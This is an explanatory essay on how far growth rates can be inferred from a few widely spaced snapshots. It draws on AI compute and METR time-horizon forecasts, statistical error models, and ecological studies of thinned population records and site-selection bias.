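# Inferring trends from a few widely spaced years: what sparse comparisons can show, and how forecasters should use them

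## What a comparison of distant years claims

Forecasters often have to judge how fast something is changing from very few measurements. They take its value in one year and again several years later, calculate the rate of change, and assume it will continue. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon did this when he compared military technology in 2000 and 2020 to forecast 2040. The method is common in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats trend extrapolation as one of the field's main methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The problem is that a straight line can be drawn through any two points, however the value changed between them.

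### GPT-2, GPT-4 and 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched the essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares OpenAI's language models GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-4, from 2023, and projects another jump of about the same size by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that by then models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

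The firmest numbers in the argument are for the computing used to train each language model, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Aschenbrenner used figures from the research organisation Epoch AI: about 4×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3×10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and somewhere from 8×10²⁴ to 4×10²⁵ for GPT-4. By those figures, GPT-4 took between 2,000 and 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2 (the chapter puts the lower end at 3,000). These are estimates, because OpenAI has not published the technical details of GPT-4. Such estimates can be quite indirect. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that took a similar amount of computing to GPT-4, from the model's test scores, and labels it "low-precision".

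Aschenbrenner added algorithmic efficiency to raw computing, to account for better methods that reach the same performance with less computing. The leading companies publish little about this, so he used prices, published research and older trends to infer a gain of ten to a hundred times. He multiplied the two gains and estimated that what he called effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He gave the name "unhobbling" to a further group of improvements, such as training on human feedback or letting a model work through a problem step by step. He thought these gains were about as large, but found them hard to put on the same scale.

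The forecast is about ability, which has no numerical measure here. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and called the analogy "highly imperfect". The analogy has some evidence behind it, since GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 outscored the vast majority of high-school students on standard exams. But the chapter has no GPT-2 exam score to compare with GPT-4's, so the size of the jump remains a judgement.

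Aschenbrenner expected 2 to 3 more orders of magnitude of raw computing and 1 to 3 of algorithmic efficiency by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5 in total. That is close to the 4.5 to 6 of the earlier period, so he expected a comparable jump in ability, this time from a smart high-school student to something like a PhD-level expert. This assumes that the inputs keep growing and, separately, that each further factor of ten adds as much ability as the last one did. He wrote that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train on.

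### Growth rates and doubling times

In what follows, a snapshot is a measurement of some quantity at one date, compared with others taken years apart. Measurements of GPT-2 (February 2019) and GPT-4 (March 2023) are two snapshots. The span is the time between the first and last snapshots, here 49 months. The spacing is the time between consecutive snapshots. Adding GPT-3 (May 2020) as a third snapshot gives spacings of 15 and 34 months.

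A growth rate is the proportion by which a quantity grows in a given time, such as 26% a year. For fast-growing quantities the doubling time, which is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double, is easier to picture. It follows from any two snapshots. Let $y_1$ be the earlier value, $y_2$ the later one, $T$ the span and $d$ the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every $d$ years goes through $T/d$ doublings in the span, so

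$$y_2 = y_1 \cdot 2^{T/d}.$$

Dividing by $y_1$ and taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts the doublings in a ratio, gives $\log_2(y_2/y_1) = T/d$, and therefore

$$d = \frac{T}{\log_2(y_2/y_1)}.$$

Suppose a quantity is 10 in 2015 and 80 in 2024. It has grown by a factor of 8, which is three doublings in nine years. That gives a doubling time of three years, or growth of about 26% a year.

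Forecasters usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 20 as 40 is from 80. Steady percentage growth, which curves upward on an ordinary scale, becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. This is what people normally mean by a "straight line" in a technology forecast. The doubling-time formula assumes this steady growth, but it gives a doubling time for any two different positive values (a negative one if the quantity fell), even if growth between them was uneven.

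Applied to training compute, the formula gives 11 to 13.3 doublings in 49 months, or one every 3.7 to 4.5 months. This is much faster than the long-run trend that Aschenbrenner cites for leading models, half an order of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 7.2 months. He knew about the gap and described the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as unusual. Extending the two-point rate to the end of 2027 would have added 3.9 to 4.7 orders of magnitude of raw compute. He projected 2 to 3, based on the longer trend and on how much he expected companies to spend. So his compute forecast does more than extend a line through two snapshots. His ability forecast comes much closer to simply extending such a line, even though ability, unlike compute, has no scale.

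Estimating a value between two snapshots is interpolation. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line from GPT-2 to the middle of the range for GPT-4 (about 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP) passes through about 5×10²² FLOP in May 2020. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3, released that month, is nearly six times higher. Someone who finds a record from the missing years can check an interpolation this way.

Extrapolation extends a fitted trend beyond the last observation, and nobody can check the result until the date arrives. It is a weaker claim than a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, extends a straight line through recent measurements of AI ability to find when the line reaches a working week, month or year. The paper presents those dates as what follows if the trend continues, and explicitly does not forecast that AI will replace software products. A forecaster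 who drops the "if" is assuming that the trend will continue, which the line alone does not establish.

### The METR time horizon

The measure of ability in that paper comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It replaces the school-age analogy with a number. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that range from one-second decisions to projects of about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

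$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

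GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the time horizons of the leading models of 2019 to 2025, and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The two-point formula gives a similar result from GPT-2 and GPT-4 alone. METR (2026) lists GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes on the original tasks, which is 162 times GPT-2's two seconds. That is 7.3 doublings in 49 months, or one every 6.7 months, compared with 6.8 months (207 days) from the fitted line.

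METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the code. Horizons for other kinds of work can be far longer or shorter. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that a horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike a direct reading of carbon dioxide in the air. They also note that the calculation does not use release dates. The method therefore did not build in the steady growth over time that METR found.

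### Questions for any such comparison

Every snapshot carries some measurement error, the gap between the recorded value and the true value at that date. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute covers a fivefold range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's best estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, is 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 5 hours to 66. To show a direction of change, the difference between snapshots has to be larger than errors of this kind, and to establish a growth rate it has to be larger still.

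The formula uses only the first and last values. Steady growth can produce them, but so can a burst followed by a stall, or a slow start followed by a surge, and each of these would suggest a different next value. Anyone who extends the line needs some reason to think that growth between the two years was steady.

The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the step from preschooler to high-school student is about as large as the step from high-school student to expert. Numerical scores have the same problem. On MATH, a test of competition problems from high-school mathematics, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in mid-2022 and above 90% by 2024, but it is unclear whether the second gain was smaller than the first or about the same. Time horizons raise a similar doubt, since going from 3 minutes to 30 may not be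 the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A long span also makes it harder to measure the same thing twice. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them. Few tests therefore stay useful from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In January 2026, METR moved its test to a larger set of tasks and lowered its estimate for GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, but it did not test GPT-2 again. A comparison that uses the newer GPT-4 figure therefore combines results from two different sets of tasks.

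Finally, a comparison depends on the choice of dates and cases. Even a single model can be dated in more than one way. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but OpenAI has said that the main phase of its training ended in 2022, and Aschenbrenner allowed for this when he estimated algorithmic progress. The choice of models can matter more. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe how the trend depended on the starting date. Models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, and models from 2024 alone gave about three. The researchers then wrote much shorter tasks so that they could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 too, and the longer record gave a doubling time of seven months.

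## How precisely a few points fix a growth rate

In METR's data, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, while the record going back to GPT-2 gave seven. Growth may have sped up, but a short span also magnifies noise, by an amount that depends on the kind of noise. Two simple statistical models cover the main cases. In the first, the quantity grows steadily and each snapshot misses the true value by an independent error. In the second, the snapshots are exact but growth is irregular, and each irregularity permanently shifts the series. In both, values are measured in doublings on a logarithmic scale, so an error of one doubling means a value is off by a factor of two.

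### Independent measurement errors

Suppose the true value follows a straight line, and the snapshot at time $t_i$ is

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i.$$

Here $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the growth rate in doublings a year and $e_i$ is the measurement error. The errors average zero, are unrelated to one another and have the same standard deviation $s$, which is their typical size. The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between line and data as small as possible. The slope of that line is

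$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2},$$

where $\bar t$ is the average date. So the estimated growth rate is a weighted sum of the snapshots, and each one's weight is proportional to the distance of its date from the average date. Every snapshot has an error variance of $s^2$ (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Multiplying each $s^2$ by the square of its weight and adding up gives

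$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{s^2}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}.$$

Two snapshots $T$ years apart each lie $T/2$ from the average date, so the sum in the denominator is $T^2/2$ and the variance is $2s^2/T^2$. The standard error is the square root of the variance, $\sqrt2\,s/T$.

If $s = 0.5$, a typical snapshot is off by a factor of about 1.4, and the standard error of the growth rate is 0.18 doublings a year over a four-year span and 0.71 over a one-year span. If the errors are normally distributed, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. So if the estimate is one doubling a year, the four-year comparison gives a range of 0.65 to 1.35, or a doubling time of about 9 to 18 months. The one-year comparison gives −0.4 to 2.4, so it does not even show that the quantity grew.

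Doubling the span halves the standard error. Adding snapshots inside the span does much less. A third snapshot exactly in the middle has a date equal to the average date, so its weight in the slope is zero. It can raise or lower the fitted line but cannot tilt it. For $n$ evenly spaced snapshots the sum works out as

$$\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{12(n-1)}\,T^2,$$

which is $0.5\,T^2$ for two or three snapshots and about $1.02\,T^2$ for ten. Going from two to ten therefore only halves the variance, and the standard error over four years falls from 0.18 to 0.12. Two snapshots 5.7 years apart would do just as well.

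An extra wave of testing can add little to a study's ability to detect differences in people's rates of change. The Berlin Ageing Study tested older people in six waves over 13 years. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* (Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick, 2024) reports that five waves would have detected these differences equally well if the study had lasted just 12 days longer.

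All of this depends on the errors being independent. A test that overstates every AI model's ability by the same factor does not affect the estimated growth rate, but one that overstates only the later models makes the estimate too high, and adding snapshots with the same fault does not correct it.

### Shocks that last

Measurement errors come and go, but in many series a surprise stays. When bad news knocks 10% off a share price, later changes start from the lower price. The standard model for this is the random walk with drift, in which the series moves each year by an average step $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $u_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

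$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + u_t.$$

The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the yearly steps. But when the steps are added together, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{(y_1-y_0)+(y_2-y_1)+\dots+(y_T-y_{T-1})}{T} = \frac{y_T-y_0}{T}.$$

When independent yearly shocks accumulate, the estimated growth rate is the total change divided by the number of years, $T$. The values in between cancel, so yearly or even monthly data give the same estimate as the first and last values alone. If each year's shock has variance $\sigma^2$, the total change has variance $T\sigma^2$ and the estimated rate has variance $\sigma^2/T$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.5 doublings a year after one year, 0.25 after four and 0.125 after sixteen, so halving it takes four times the span.

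The classic statement of this result comes from finance. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, modelled the logarithm of stock prices as a random walk with drift and showed that the accuracy of the estimated average return depends only on the length of the record, not on the number of observations in it. He used a mean return of about 10% a year and a variance of 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 20%, as typical values for the American market. With those values, the standard error over the 52 years his data covered is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% range for the expected return runs from under 5% to over 15%. Getting the standard error down to one point would take 400 years of data. No such record exists, and its early centuries would be of little use for estimating returns in today's market.

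The rule about intermediate points assumes that the shocks are about the same size throughout, but in Merton's data they were not. The monthly variance of market returns in 1930–34 was about sixteen times that of 1962–66. When some periods are much noisier than others, giving the calm periods more weight improves the estimate, and this requires data from inside the span. For the return on stocks above the interest rate, the weighted estimate differed from the plain average by 2.2 percentage points a year, even with half a century of data.

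When yearly values follow a random walk, a least-squares line estimates the growth rate no more precisely than a simple comparison of the first and last values. With ten yearly values, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 5% larger than that of the two-point rate. The bigger problem is that the textbook formula typically understates the slope's standard error by a factor of about three and a half, because it treats the ten values as independent evidence. The fitted trend can therefore look much more certain than it is.

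Real series usually contain both kinds of noise. The variance of the two-point rate is then the sum of the two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{2s^2}{T^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

Measurement error contributes more than lasting shocks over short spans, but its contribution shrinks faster as the span grows. The two are equal when $T = 2s^2/\sigma^2$, which is two years if $s$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. With those values, the standard error over four years is 0.31 doublings a year, compared with 0.18 from measurement error alone.

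### What the snapshots in between are for

Intermediate snapshots are useful because they show how large the noise is, even if they barely sharpen the estimate of the growth rate. Merton found that daily data do not improve the estimate of the average return but greatly improve the estimate of the variance. Over the same years, the standard error of a variance estimated from annual data is about nineteen times that of one estimated from daily data.

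Noise is estimated from how far the snapshots lie from the fitted line. Two snapshots always lie exactly on it, whatever their errors, so they contain no information about $s$. Statisticians measure this information in degrees of freedom, which for a straight line is the number of snapshots minus two. With few degrees of freedom, the estimate of $s$ is unreliable, so the interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96, taken from Student's t distribution. The table below shows the effect for evenly spaced snapshots over four years when the estimate of $s$ is 0.5.

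| Snapshots | Standard error (doublings a year) | Degrees of freedom | 95% multiplier | Interval around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1 | 12.7 | ±2.2 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 3 | 3.2 | ±0.50 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 8 | 2.3 | ±0.29 |

Going from three snapshots to ten makes the interval nearly eight times narrower. The slope's standard error falls by only 30%, so most of the gain comes from estimating the size of the error more precisely.

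Three snapshots are too few to estimate $s$ reliably. Suppose they are 0, 2.6 and 4 doublings above the starting value, at years 0, 2 and 4. The growth rate is one doubling a year, the middle snapshot lies 0.6 above the line between the other two, and the estimate of $s$ is 0.49. The 95% interval then runs from −1.2 to 3.2 doublings a year, which is too wide to be useful. If the middle snapshot had fallen on the line, the formula would have given an error of zero and an interval with no width, which is worse. About 8% of the time, three snapshots give an estimate of $s$ less than a tenth of its true size. Three snapshots that fall close to a line are therefore weak evidence that the measurements are precise.

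Two snapshots can still give a growth rate with an interval, but only if $s$ comes from outside information about their errors. A laboratory can measure the same thing repeatedly, and METR publishes an interval with each time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 that interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings and implies a standard deviation of a little under one doubling. (This treats the errors as symmetrical, which they are not quite.) As an illustration, if the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-4 had independent errors with a standard deviation of one doubling each, the two-point rate of 1.8 doublings a year over 49 months would have a standard error of 0.35. The doubling time of 6.7 months would then have a 95% range of roughly 5 to 11 months.

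Intermediate snapshots also let us test whether the line is straight, and an outside figure for the error helps here too. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-3 lies about 2.5 doublings above the straight line from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If all three estimates had a standard deviation of half a doubling, measurement error would typically put GPT-3 about 0.6 doublings from the line. The actual gap is about four times that, too large for errors of this size to plausibly explain, so growth must have been faster before GPT-3 than after it. Smaller bends are much harder to detect.

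### Where to put the measurements

If an experimenter can choose when to measure and the relationship is certainly a straight line, the best plan is to take half the measurements at each end of the range and none between. The variance of the slope is smallest when $\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2$ is largest, and this plan puts every measurement $T/2$ from the middle of the range, which is as far as possible. Ten measurements arranged this way over four years give a standard error of 0.08 doublings a year, compared with 0.12 for ten evenly spaced ones.

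David and Arens (1959), in *Optimal Spacing in Regression Analysis*, describe a practical use for measuring at only two settings. A technician calibrating many instruments, each known to respond almost in proportion over the range in question, may need only two observations per instrument. If the errors are not negligible, several observations at each setting may be enough, which is convenient when changing the setting takes more work than repeating a measurement. Brandmaier and colleagues likewise recommend that a researcher who can afford six brain scans over three years do three at the start and three at the end, if change is truly linear. By the slope formula, the estimated rate of change then has less than half the variance it would have with six evenly spaced scans.

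The weak point is the assumption that the fitted line has the right shape. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, argued that a fitted equation is always wrong to some extent, and that a design should allow for this. They considered an experimenter who fits a straight line across some range when the true relationship is a gentle curve. The line misses the curve partly because of random error in the measurements (variance error) and partly because it is the wrong shape (bias error). Spreading the measurements further apart always reduces the variance error, but it reduces the bias error only up to a certain spread, and beyond that increases it.

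Box and Draper asked which spread of measurements minimises the combined error from bias and random error, averaged over the whole range. They defined spread as the root-mean-square distance of the measurements from the middle, in units of half the range, so a design with every measurement at the two ends has a spread of 1. The best spread is 0.58 if bias is the only error, 0.62 if bias and random error contribute equally, and still only 0.72 if random error contributes four times as much as bias. They concluded that a designer who has to simplify might do better to ignore random error than to ignore bias. Ten evenly spaced measurements, which looked wasteful by the slope formula, have a spread of 0.64, very near their recommendation.

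A forecaster who wants only the average growth between two dates can still get it from measurements at those dates, apart from measurement error, whatever the shape of the curve. Box and Draper wanted a line that matches the curve everywhere in the range, and a line through the two ends can be wrong for the years in between. For a quadratic curve, such a line has six times the mean squared bias of a line fitted to measurements spread evenly over the range.

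They also wanted a design to have a good chance of detecting when a straight line is wrong, which requires some measurements inside the range. Repeating the measurements at the ends isn't enough. Three scans at the start and three at the end leave four degrees of freedom for estimating the error, but they can't show whether the path between was straight or curved.

### The dispute over two-wave studies

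Psychologists have argued about this for decades, because studies that test the same people twice are cheap and common. *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study*, a guide to data from a large American study of adolescent brain development, repeats a 1982 warning by David Rogosa and colleagues that two waves of data are better than one, though perhaps not by much. The guide accepts two waves for before-and-after tests of an exposure and for studies mainly meant to predict later scores from earlier ones.

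Singer and Willett objected in 2003, in *A Framework for Investigating Change over Time*, to measuring change with only two waves of data. Two waves cannot show the shape of a person's change, which may have come all at once after the first test or only shortly before the second. With two waves, real change also can't be separated from measurement error. If chance makes the first score too low and the second too high, the person only seems to improve. Singer and Willett wanted at least three waves. An outside estimate of the measurement error solves the second problem, but showing the shape of the change requires more waves.

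In *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, Parsons and McCormick (2024) simulated 1,000 samples of 200 people whose true rates of change they knew. With only the first two time points, the estimated average rate was right on average, but it varied about three times as much from sample to sample as with five. The estimated rates for individuals correlated only 0.41 with the true rates, and increasing the samples to 2,000 people did not improve this. Brandmaier and colleagues, including McCormick, replied that each added time point had also made the study a year longer. When they held the length constant, two measurements four years apart estimated individual rates almost as precisely as yearly measurements over the same four years. The two-point design therefore did poorly in the simulation mainly because its measurements were only a year apart.

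Forecasters are mostly in the harder of these two positions. A psychologist can average the errors of 200 people, but there is only one history of AI training compute. Waiting longer between measurements, as Brandmaier and colleagues propose, still works for a single series, but more data can be lost during the wait. In the Berlin study, about 17% of the participants dropped out each year. Long technological records can also lose data. For example, METR did not test GPT-2 again when it moved to a new set of tasks.

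### When two snapshots are enough

Two widely spaced observations can measure the average growth rate between their dates well. The path between them does not affect that average, and lasting shocks do not make it less accurate because they are part of the growth being measured. An investor can look up almost exactly what American stocks returned between 1926 and 1978. The uncertainty in Merton's calculation is about the underlying expected return, which the investor needs for decisions about the future. Anyone who uses a past average to estimate the underlying drift has to include the $\sigma^2/T$ term in the estimate's variance. A forecast based on that estimate is also subject to new shocks, with more of them the longer the forecast horizon.

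For the past average, then, the only statistical obstacle is measurement error. The forecaster needs an estimate of that error from a source other than the two snapshots, and the total change must be large relative to it. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the total change is about ±2.8$s$. A change smaller than that does not establish even the direction. To estimate the growth rate to within 20%, the change must be about 14$s$. With $s = 0.5$, these thresholds are 1.4 doublings (a factor of 2.6) and about 7 doublings (a factor of 120).

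Training compute grew by 11 to 13.3 doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which passes the stricter test if its errors are one doubling. The time horizon grew by 7.3 doublings. With errors of the same size, it clearly increased, but we know its growth rate only to within about 38%.

Both snapshots also have to measure the same quantity in the same way, and the choice of dates must not depend on their values. These formulas treat the errors at the two ends as random, so if someone has picked a low starting year and a high final year, the errors no longer average zero and the true rate can lie well outside the interval.

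## What happens when long records are thinned, and who chooses the years

The formulas for the precision of a growth rate rely on simple assumptions about noise. Ecologists can test how accurate sparse comparisons are with real noise, because some have counted the same animal populations almost every year for decades. They delete most of the years from such a record and compare the trend in the remaining years with the trend in the full record. Repeating this for many populations shows how often a sparse record gives the wrong direction of change, and how often the wrong size.

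### Fewer readings or fewer years

Wauchope, Amano and colleagues (2019), in *When can we trust population trends?*, developed a test of this kind for two separate effects, the interval between samples and the length of the study, and applied it to 29,226 records of waterbird populations across North America. If a sample showed a statistically significant trend (one too steep to be likely by chance in an unchanging population), the trend's direction was usually right, even if the sample covered only a few years, but its size was often wrong. Infrequent but regular counts were surprisingly good at finding the direction but poor at finding the size. Samples with no significant trend were harder to interpret. Only many years of counts could give confidence that a population was stable, and a missed decline was more likely than a missed increase.

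Cortés-Guzmán, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Robust estimates of biodiversity change require high-resolution time series*, measured how often thinned records give the wrong direction or size for a trend. They used 1,353 records of invertebrates from river beds in 18 European countries, each lasting 10 to 29 years with few gaps. For each site they fitted a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to measures such as the number of animals and the number of different kinds. Then they removed readings and fitted the line again. They counted the direction as right if the new slope had the same sign as the original, and the size as right if it was within one standard error of the original.

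| Readings kept | Right direction | Right size |
|---|---|---|
| Every second year | 87% | 78% |
| Every fourth year | 78% | 51% |
| Every sixth year | 73% | 39% |
| Every fourth year, without the last reading | 68% | 27% |
| Nine years out of ten | 88% | 86% |
| Two years out of ten | 52% | 8% |

In a ten-year record, a reading every sixth year leaves only two data points. Across all the records, that schedule still gave the trend's direction correctly for nearly three sites in four, but its size correctly for fewer than two in five.

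Shortening the study reduced accuracy more than spacing out the readings did, as the formula for the slope predicts. The last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable with the others, because they use only the first ten years of each record. But the fourth row shows the same effect in the full records, where dropping one reading from the end nearly halved the share of sites whose estimated trend was the right size.

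The test for size is strict, because even a second full record of equal quality, with independent errors, would fall within one standard error of the first only about 52% of the time. The test is also lenient in one way, because the thinned records use readings from the same full records they are compared with. Cortés-Guzmán and colleagues therefore also compared two separate monitoring programmes at 485 pairs of neighbouring sites. One had monitored its sites for 8.7 years on average and the other for 2.8. Their trends agreed in direction at 53% of the pairs, hardly better than chance, and in size at 12%.

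The trends were hard to estimate partly because these populations changed slowly. The average trend in the full records was between 0.4% and 1.1% a year, depending on the measure. Slopes from two years of data differed from the ten-year trend in the number of animals by an average of 39 percentage points a year.

### How long a trend takes to show

White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, asked how many years of counting it takes to detect that a population is changing. The data were 822 unbroken records of vertebrates, mostly birds, each at least 35 years long. White cut each record into every possible run of consecutive years and calculated what share of the runs of each length had a statistically significant slope. The minimum time was the shortest length at which at least 80% of the runs had a significant slope.

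The minimum number of years needed to detect a trend averaged 15.9. About 72% of the populations needed at least 10 years, and 31% needed at least 20. Three properties of a record explained about three quarters of this variation: how steep the trend was, how much the population varied from year to year, and how closely each year resembled the one before. Generation length and other facts about a species' biology explained almost nothing more. A fixed minimum number of years is therefore a poor rule, even among vertebrates.

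White counted a run with a significant slope as a detection whether or not the slope matched the long-term trend, and did not check the slope's size, so the percentages do not measure how often a short record misleads. Bahlai, White and colleagues (2021), in *The broken window*, tested for misleading trends directly, in a single population. Researchers at a field station in Michigan had caught fireflies on sticky traps every year from 2004 to 2015. The numbers rose and fell in a cycle of about six years, with no overall trend. Bahlai and colleagues fitted a line to every run of three or more consecutive years, 55 in all, and 27 of the lines had a significant slope that would have misled someone who had only those years.

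About seven in ten of the runs shorter than seven years were misleading, compared with 3 of the 21 runs of seven years or more. The longer runs also had smaller errors. With the counts rescaled to a standard deviation of one, their slopes differed from the slope of the full record by at most 0.17 units a year, compared with up to 1.2 across all the runs.

The short runs also looked more convincing than the long ones. From 2005 to 2008 the fireflies declined so steeply that, by the usual test, the odds of such a slope arising by chance were about 3 in a million. But the test treated repeated readings within a year as independent, even though they shared the same good or bad season, and the data covered only four seasons. Bahlai and colleagues found that the line tended to fit worse as they added years, because the added years contained more of the cycle. A close fit over a few years therefore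 did not show that the trend would hold over twelve.

This seems to conflict with the finding that significant trends in waterbirds usually had the right direction. The difference may come from the populations studied. If a population has no long-term trend, any significant slope is a false alarm, but many of the significant slopes in a large collection of rising or falling populations will be real. A forecaster with one series does not know in advance whether its population has a long-term trend.

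### Records that begin at a peak

In the thinning experiments, the researchers removed years by a mechanical rule. In practice, people choose where and when a record begins, and they often choose a place and time with a lot to count. A biologist who wants to study a species will usually go where it is abundant. If its numbers fluctuate, some of those places will be having an unusually good year, so later counts will tend to be lower even if the species is not declining. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme readings to be followed by more ordinary ones.

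Fournier, White and Heard (2019), in *Site-selection bias and apparent population declines in long-term studies*, simulated how choosing the largest populations to study affects the trends found. Each of their 10,000 simulations had 20 populations that fluctuated around a constant level, and an imaginary researcher followed the two that were largest in the first year. The researcher found more declines than increases, even in studies lasting 100 years, and the false declines were steepest in the shortest studies. Following the largest five or ten populations instead made almost no difference. When the researcher picked two populations at random, the trends centred on zero.

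The false decline looks steepest in short studies, as a rough calculation shows. If populations typically vary by 20% around their average, the two largest of 20 populations will start about a third above average. If half of any excess disappears each year, as in the simulation, nearly all of the false decline happens in the first few years. A longer study spreads the same drop over more years, so the decline per year looks smaller.

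Fournier and colleagues tested whether real records have this flaw by removing the early years, which should make declines look milder if studies tend to begin in good years. Removing the first ten years did so for 65% of 346 vertebrate populations with a declining trend, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The estimated slope changed at least twofold for 14% of the populations. The researchers acknowledged that the real declines may instead have been steepest in the 1960s, when most of the records began. *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* applied the same check by removing the first five survey points from each record. Mentges et al. (2020) also found the bias strongest in short series, and recommended choosing sites systematically.

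Fournier and colleagues traced the warning about site selection bias to a 1991 article on amphibians by Pechmann and others, and found that only one of the 478 articles that cited the article mentioned the problem. The usual advice is never to choose sites for their abundance, but McClure and Rolek (2023) argue in *Pitfalls arising from site selection bias in population monitoring defy simple heuristics* that such simple rules are not enough.

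The bias can also run the other way. Studies that begin because a species has become rare will tend to find a recovery. Something similar can happen in AI when researchers build a test from questions that current models get wrong. Some of those wrong answers are bad luck, so the next model will score higher even if it is no more capable.

### Choosing the first and last year

Someone who has the whole record can do more harm by picking the years that suit a claim. The firefly data support a claim of steep decline from 2005 to 2008, but not from 2004 to 2015.

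Suppose an analyst has ten yearly snapshots of a quantity that is not growing, with independent measurement errors of standard deviation $s$. A comparison between two years fixed in advance has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant rise. If the analyst can instead start from any of the first three years and finish at any of the last three, there are nine possible pairs, and the chance that at least one shows a significant rise is about 15%. The largest rise among the nine pairs averages $1.7s$. With $s = 0.5$ doublings, that is apparent growth by a factor of 1.8.

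The choice of years matters even when nobody doubts that the quantity is growing. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 (using the middle of the range for GPT-4) allow three comparisons.

| First and last model | Doubling time | Growth if continued for four years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 2.4 months | about 1,000,000 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 5.8 months | about 300 times |
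| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 4.0 months | about 4,000 times |

Each row correctly describes the growth between its two dates. But by choosing which single row to show, an author can make growth over the next four years look more than 3,000 times larger or smaller without misreporting any figure.

### The best performer to date

Forecasts of AI often follow the best result so far, such as the longest time horizon that any model has reached. This kind of series can never go down, so a rise between two dates is weak evidence of progress. Any argument based on the series has to rely on how fast it grew.

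The record also depends on how many models people have tested. Suppose every model has the same true ability and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one doubling. On average, the best result will be 0.6 doublings above the true value after two tests and 1.9 above it after 20. The record rises by 1.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2.5, only because more tests give more chances for a lucky error. This is too small to explain the trend in time horizons, which is about seven doublings in four years at a doubling time of 207 days. But it could easily distort a comparison of two neighbouring years, particularly if the number of models tested was growing quickly.

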